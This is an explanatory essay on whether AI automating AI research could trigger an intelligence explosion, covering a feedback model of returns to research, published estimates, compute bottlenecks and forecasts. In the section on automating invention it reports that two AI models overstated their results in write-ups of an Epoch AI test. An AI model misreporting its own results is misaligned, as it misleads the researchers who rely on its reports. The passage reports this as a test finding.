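The AI researcher François Chollet argued in 2017 that science already improves itself in the way Good described. Scientists build better instruments and software and use them to do more science. The number of scientists and their budgets have grown exponentially, but Chollet judged that progress has been roughly linear. He argued that the easy discoveries run out and that researchers in a large field spend more of their time keeping up with one another.

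The philosopher David Thorstad adds that a fast takeoff would take more than a burst of progress. Growth would have to keep accelerating until machines were far more capable than people, and a single lasting bottleneck could stop it. Part of the evidence comes from the economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues, who reported in 2020 that doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

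A blog post from Princeton CITP, a centre for technology policy, predicts that machine design will show the same kind of diminishing returns as chess. In its example, intelligence grows at a rate proportional to its own logarithm, so after time T it would have grown roughly as T × log T, which is barely faster than linear growth.

Naam (2026), in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, estimates from current data that the loop in which AI improves AI would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. Naam still expects very rapid progress by the standards of other technologies, and concedes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

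### A feedback loop with diminishing returns

A simple model shows what the sceptics need to establish. Let S be software efficiency, the amount of research that a fixed stock of chips can do when it runs the best available AI. Let R be all the research done so far, and suppose that

S = R^r

The exponent r, the returns to research, is the number of times S doubles when R doubles once. If AI does all the research, then research accumulates at the rate

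dR/dt = S

Doubling S requires R to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the one before. But the AI now does research twice as fast, so each doubling takes 2^(1/r)/2, or 2^(1/r − 1), times as long as the one before.

| Returns to research, r | Research needed, compared with the previous doubling | Time needed, compared with the previous doubling | Time for ten doublings if the first takes a year |
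|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.69 times | 1.35 times | 53 years |
| 1 | 2 times | The same | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 1.78 times | 0.89 times | 6.3 years |
| 2 | 1.41 times | 0.71 times | 3.3 years |

Returns diminish in every row. When r is 1.2, each doubling takes 78 percent more research than the last but still comes sooner, because the AI works 100 percent faster. When r is 0.7, each doubling takes 169 percent more research, so it comes later despite the same gain in speed.

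The starting speed also matters. An r below 1 rules out growth that keeps accelerating, but it still allows a large, quick burst if progress starts fast enough. If r is 0.7 and the first doubling of software efficiency takes a month, software becomes 32 times as efficient in about ten months, even though each doubling takes longer than the last.

If r stayed at 1.2 forever, all the doublings in the table's third row would fit into 9.2 years, and S would then be infinite. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* argues that such growth is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest, because the time for each trip around the loop would have to fall rapidly towards zero. In this example, the 60th doubling would take under ten hours, which is too fast for a developer who needs weeks to train and test a model. Growth could still be faster than exponential if, for instance, every generation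 took three months but multiplied efficiency by more than the last. Efficiency would then be finite on any given date, though perhaps enormous.

### Why learning curves don't reveal r

Unlike a scaling exponent, r measures how much research it takes to find methods that have the same effect as more compute. Suppose reducible loss is proportional to effective compute to the power −0.15. On fixed hardware, effective compute is proportional to S, so the loss is proportional to R^(−0.15r). As research accumulates, the loss falls with an exponent of 0.18 if r is 1.2 and 0.105 if r is 0.7. Both curves are power laws with small exponents and look like diminishing returns, but progress accelerates in the first case and slows in the second. To find r from such a curve, a forecaster would have to divide its exponent by the scaling exponent.

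A human practice curve is even less informative about r, because practice doesn't feed back on itself in this way. For example, a pianist who improves doesn't get more hours in the day to practise.

Chollet's observation about science doesn't determine r either. Exponential growth in research gives progress that looks linear on a logarithmic scale even when r is well above 1, just as exponential growth in compute gives steady improvement.

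In computer chips, ideas became much harder to find while returns stayed far above the threshold. Research effort rose 18-fold over about four decades, or roughly 7 percent a year. Chip density doubled every two years, which is a continuous growth rate of about 35 percent a year. The ratio of the two rates implies an r of about 5. There was no explosion because people, rather than the chips, did most of the research. Chips are an unusually favourable case, though. For the US economy as a whole, Bloom's results imply an r of only about a third.

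### Estimates of r

Researchers usually estimate r by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research inputs. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Karthik Tadepalli of GovAI, a research organisation, puts these rates at 0.92 and 0.86 a year, which gives an r of about 1.07. At these rates, efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year and research staff about 2.4-fold.

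Tadepalli compares this with earlier estimates. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, published two reports in 2025. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson gave only a range for r in the first, and Davidson and Thomas Houlden gave a central figure in the second. Other estimates come from Epoch AI, which studied chess programs. *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* explains that Epoch AI chose them partly because few kinds of software have detailed records of their progress. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill later made estimates for language models and computer vision in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*.

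| Organisation | Evidence | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2024 | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Forethought, first report | Several kinds of software | – | 1–4 |
| Forethought, second report | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Epoch AI, 2025 | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Epoch AI, 2025 | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| GovAI, 2026 | Mostly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

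Most of the central estimates are slightly above 1, but most of the ranges extend well below it. Several estimates also rely on the same few records of progress, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

Efficiency is the main source of uncertainty. Tadepalli prefers to measure it by the computation needed to run a model that reaches a given score on a test of graduate-level science questions, since this determines how many AI researchers a set of chips can support. Prices of open-weight models imply that this computation has fallen about 3.2-fold a year, not counting hardware improvements. But these prices cover few models and a short period, and other measures of efficiency progress differ from one another by up to a factor of ten. The data on staff and efficiency also come from different years.

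Tadepalli drew 200,000 combinations of plausible values for the model's inputs, and a self-sustaining acceleration occurred in 49 percent of them. Tadepalli warns against reading this as a 49 percent chance that it will happen. Knowing the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than all the other inputs combined.

### How strong is the loop today?

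The simple model assumes that AI already does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether better models now help human researchers enough for progress to sustain itself. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index and take r to be 1, since both efficiency and research inputs have roughly tripled each year. By their figures, a 2.7-fold gain in efficiency raises a model's score by about 6.5 points. For progress to sustain itself, each point must therefore increase research effort by about 1/6.5, or 15 percent.

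Engineers at Anthropic reported in 2026 that the company's Claude models made them four times as productive. The models had gained about 16 points since Anthropic launched its coding agent in February 2025, when the effect on productivity was unclear. If the full fourfold gain is real, each point added about 9 percent, a little over half of what the loop needs. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very likely overestimated the gain.

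Naam's chart of the loop's strength uses the same model. If Naam keeps the other values unchanged, a loop that is 5 to 10 times too weak corresponds to a gain of 1.5 to 3 percent per point, or a total speed-up of 1.3 to 1.6 times over the 16 points. Much of the difference between the two estimates may therefore come from how much each assumes AI now helps researchers.

*Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports an estimate by METR that falls between them. METR found that Anthropic's benchmark scores improved as much in one year as they previously would have in two, and attributed 80 percent of the acceleration to AI, with substantial uncertainty. Without AI, the company would have made 1.2 years' progress instead of two, so AI sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7. Anthropic commissioned the assessment and redacted the evidence that METR found most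 useful, so outsiders can't fully check the estimate.

Any of these figures could change. Cunningham and colleagues believe that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. A feedback loop that is too weak for a fast takeoff today could become strong enough within a few generations of models.

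### A shortage of compute for experiments

AI researchers usually test an idea by training a model, which takes chips. If the number of automated researchers rises sharply while the number of chips stays the same, there will be more ideas waiting to be tested and fewer chips available for each.

This could reduce r substantially. Suppose compute contributes two thirds of research effort and labour one third, so that doubling labour alone multiplies effort by 2^(1/3), a 26 percent increase. If only labour grows, an r estimated for all inputs together then falls to a third of its value. Even the estimate of 1.89 for language models would fall to 0.63. An automatically generated summary of *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* gives the same threefold reduction, which according to the summary takes returns below 1.

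But good researchers can save compute by choosing better experiments or running smaller ones. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how far labour can replace compute in this way. Using figures for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, they looked at how much more compute the companies used per employee as compute became cheaper relative to wages.

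Whitfill and Wu's measure is the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute. If it is above 1, extra labour can make up for a shortage of compute, and an explosion remains possible. If it is below 1, research effort has a ceiling however many AI researchers there are. An explosion would then require ideas to become so much easier to find that even a fixed human staff could produce one, which they consider fairly implausible.

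Their first estimate was 2.58, well above 1. When they allowed for the growing size of the largest models, by counting the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run instead of its raw compute, the estimate fell to −0.10. Negative values are impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

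The second result is weak evidence of a bottleneck. Whitfill and Wu had no record of how much compute each company spent on research, so they assumed it was always a third of the compute spent on training. This assumption holds the number of possible frontier experiments constant, and they acknowledge that it could make their estimate badly wrong. They also had only 27 observations, each for one company in one year.

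A ceiling on research effort may be high enough to allow very fast progress for a time. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson discusses a standard formula from economics in which the elasticity is about 0.83. If compute and labour have equal weight, the speed of research is

(0.5 × K^(−0.2) + 0.5 × L^(−0.2))^(−5)

where K is compute and L is labour, both measured relative to today's level. With K fixed at 1, ten times the labour makes research 2.8 times as fast, and a thousand times the labour makes it about 10 times as fast. Unlimited labour makes it 32 times as fast, close to the figure of 30 that Davidson gives. At 30 times the current speed, ten years of progress would take four months. But the ceiling depends heavily on the elasticity, and the post quotes Epoch AI as saying that no good estimate of it exists for AI research.

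Bottlenecks can also turn an acceleration into what Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. Suppose training a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduced the compute for that process to zero, training would become only twice as efficient. Some improvements also have a natural limit. Code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can't become more than twice as fast on that chip.

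### Methods that pay off only at large scale

Estimates of r may be too high because companies were increasing compute while their methods improved. Some methods help large models much more than small ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the network for each token. In the example, which uses invented numbers, the design has the same benefit as multiplying compute by 1.1 in a training run of 10^20 operations and by 4 in a run of 10^25. If researchers find such a method while runs are small and measure its benefit after runs have grown, they will credit the research with a gain that came partly from extra compute.

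The effect could be very large. Tadepalli cites a study by Hans Gundlach and colleagues that accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Methods that help equally at every scale contributed only about 2.6-fold of that gain. If only those methods counted, efficiency would have grown by 9 percent a year and r would be about 0.1.

However, that would remove too much. A company with a large, fixed stock of chips can still use every method that works at that scale. It loses only the extra benefit each method would have gained from more chips. Davidson thinks this loss is small because companies probably measure their progress every few months, before compute has grown much.

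The same post gives a worked example, also with invented numbers. A company trains its 2025 model with 10^25 operations and its 2026 model with 3 × 10^25. Matching the 2026 model with 2025 methods would have taken 10^26 operations, so the gain appears to be 3.3-fold. To remove the effect of scale, the company should train a model with the 2026 methods and only 10^25 operations. If the 2025 methods need 2.5 × 10^25 operations to match that model, a 2.5-fold gain would remain on fixed hardware.

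This correction is about 24 percent on a logarithmic scale, the scale that matters for r, and would lower an estimate of r from 1.2 to 0.9. So although it is small compared with the uncertainty in r, it could still change the forecast from acceleration to slowdown. Companies could measure its real size by running the comparison on their own models, and Davidson asks them to publish the data.

Fixed hardware could also keep automated researchers from finding such methods, because a better method can look worse in small experiments. Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026) raises this problem for researchers with small experiment budgets.

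### Can AI do all of the research?

If AI can do only part of AI research, the people doing the rest limit how fast the research can go. Suppose AI does 90 percent of the tasks and has unlimited compute. In Tadepalli's model, if no task can make up for another, research can be at most 10 times as fast as with people alone. Under Tadepalli's preferred assumption about how far tasks can substitute for one another, the limit is about 370 times.

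Tadepalli expects this limit to rise quickly. Judging by METR's time horizons, each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60 percent of the research work that still needs people. The most likely constraint in the model is therefore efficiency, which determines how many AI researchers the chips can run. But this assumes that an AI can do every task shorter than its horizon, and some short research tasks may require an ability that current AIs lack.

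Inventing a new method may be one of them. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test in which models had to find a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published. The models had never seen the human technique, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. They could use thousands of dollars' worth of processor time for experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human technique's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups.

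TasteVal tested the choice of experiments rather than invention. Epoch AI's test is closer to what an intelligence explosion would require, but so far it covers only one invention. It is also hard to repeat with newer models, because two of them already knew about the human technique. Those two did better but still didn't fully solve the task.

AI might not need to invent much for progress to speed up. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out that developers can put improved software to work on research almost immediately, whereas new hardware has to wait for factories and construction. Many small improvements could therefore build on one another quickly. They might not keep coming, though, because agents that optimise a fixed program often run out of improvements they can find, as METR saw in the NanoGPT speedrun.

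### Arguments from human brains

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, cited human evolution as evidence against steeply diminishing returns to intelligence. The brains of human ancestors grew several times larger over a few million years, and the later stages do not seem to have needed vastly more natural selection than the earlier ones. Yudkowsky argued that if returns had been diminishing steeply, evolution should have slowed down or the extra brain tissue should have brought little benefit. Instead, humans became able to do things that chimpanzees cannot, such as travel to the moon.

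Paul Christiano replied in 2018 that natural selection favoured chimpanzees that survived and reproduced, and did little to make them good at technology or at passing on knowledge. The ancestors of humans began to benefit from those abilities fairly late, so a modest change in the brain could have had an enormous effect. AI developers, by contrast, already select for useful work at every stage. Christiano therefore expects each improvement to make AI more useful as it arrives, and somewhat weaker systems to transform the economy before very powerful ones exist.

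This is a good reason to doubt a sudden jump from useless to superhuman AI, but it implies little about r. Progress can be continuous and still accelerate, and a takeoff that is slow by Christiano's definition can still be very fast by ordinary standards. It is also hard to estimate r from the evolutionary record, because nobody knows how much research a given amount of natural selection is equivalent to.

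The AI researcher Beren Millidge has pointed out that people's brains are similar in size and structure, but a few people can do mathematics that most could never learn. This is puzzling because scaling laws would not predict it. With Kaplan's exponent of 0.076 for parameters, a network 20 percent larger has a loss only 1.4 percent lower.

One explanation is that people differ very little on an absolute scale, but small differences matter a great deal in hard problems and in competition. If so, even slow progress in AI could have dramatic effects as models pass the human range. Another explanation is that brain size matters less than how the brain is organised and what the person has practised. In that case, better software could achieve much more on existing chips. Both explanations make large gains near the human level more plausible, but neither shows how much research those gains would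 take, because evolution produced exceptional mathematicians without anyone knowing how to design one.

### Current forecasts

Patel expects superintelligence by 2030. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) predicts that AI research systems will make as much progress in a single year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6, which came out about six years apart. If effective compute grew tenfold a year over that time, as Genewein and colleagues estimate for recent growth, it rose about a millionfold, or 20 doublings.

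Better algorithms now double effective compute about every seven and a half months, if they improve it threefold a year. In the feedback model, to fit 20 doublings into one year on fixed hardware, the first would have to take about six weeks if r is 1.2, which is about five times faster than today. It would have to take 18 days if r is 1, and eight hours if r is 0.7, which is about 700 times faster than today. New chips would reduce the number of doublings software has to supply, but only slightly over one year. Patel's forecast is therefore demanding even if r is a little above 1, and almost impossible if r is well below it.

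Patel argues that AI is well suited to AI research because the results are easy to check, for example by measuring loss on new text or how quickly a model masters an unfamiliar video game. One critic objects that most of the work lies in finding measures that models can't game. Patel replies that discoveries about learning tend to apply widely, citing the transformer, which was built for translation and later worked for images too. Patel also cites a study, which the podcast helped to fund, that found better data explained more of the progress in pre-training since 2019 than better architectures. The main improvements were in filtering text and generating synthetic text, which machine learning researchers can do without expertise in other fields.

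Other forecasters give an explosion lower odds. In a debate that Patel published on 27 November 2026, the researcher Ege Erdil put the chance of an explosion that yields AI better than any human expert before 2029 at about 20 percent. His median date for full automation was 2040. In August 2025, METR asked how likely the growth rate of effective compute was to triple by 2029. The median answer was 20 percent among experts and 8 percent among people with a strong forecasting record. In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave a 60 percent chance that an AI system able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. Such a system would not necessarily lead to an explosion, since the successor might take just as long to build a further improvement.

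Cunningham and colleagues think a self-sustaining acceleration is more likely in the near term for narrow abilities, such as improving algorithms, than for abilities useful across the economy. A takeoff could then be fast inside AI companies and much slower elsewhere.

Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, expect something similar even though they believe an explosion in capabilities has already begun. They consider growth above 10 percent a year extremely unlikely in advanced economies over the next 10 to 15 years, and 4 to 5 percent a more reasonable baseline. Double-digit growth would require firms to automate work quickly across the whole economy, and buyers to keep spending heavily on whatever becomes automated. If the world economy grew at 4 to 5 percent a year, it would take about 14 to 18 years to double, which is too slow to meet even Christiano's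 definition of a slow takeoff.
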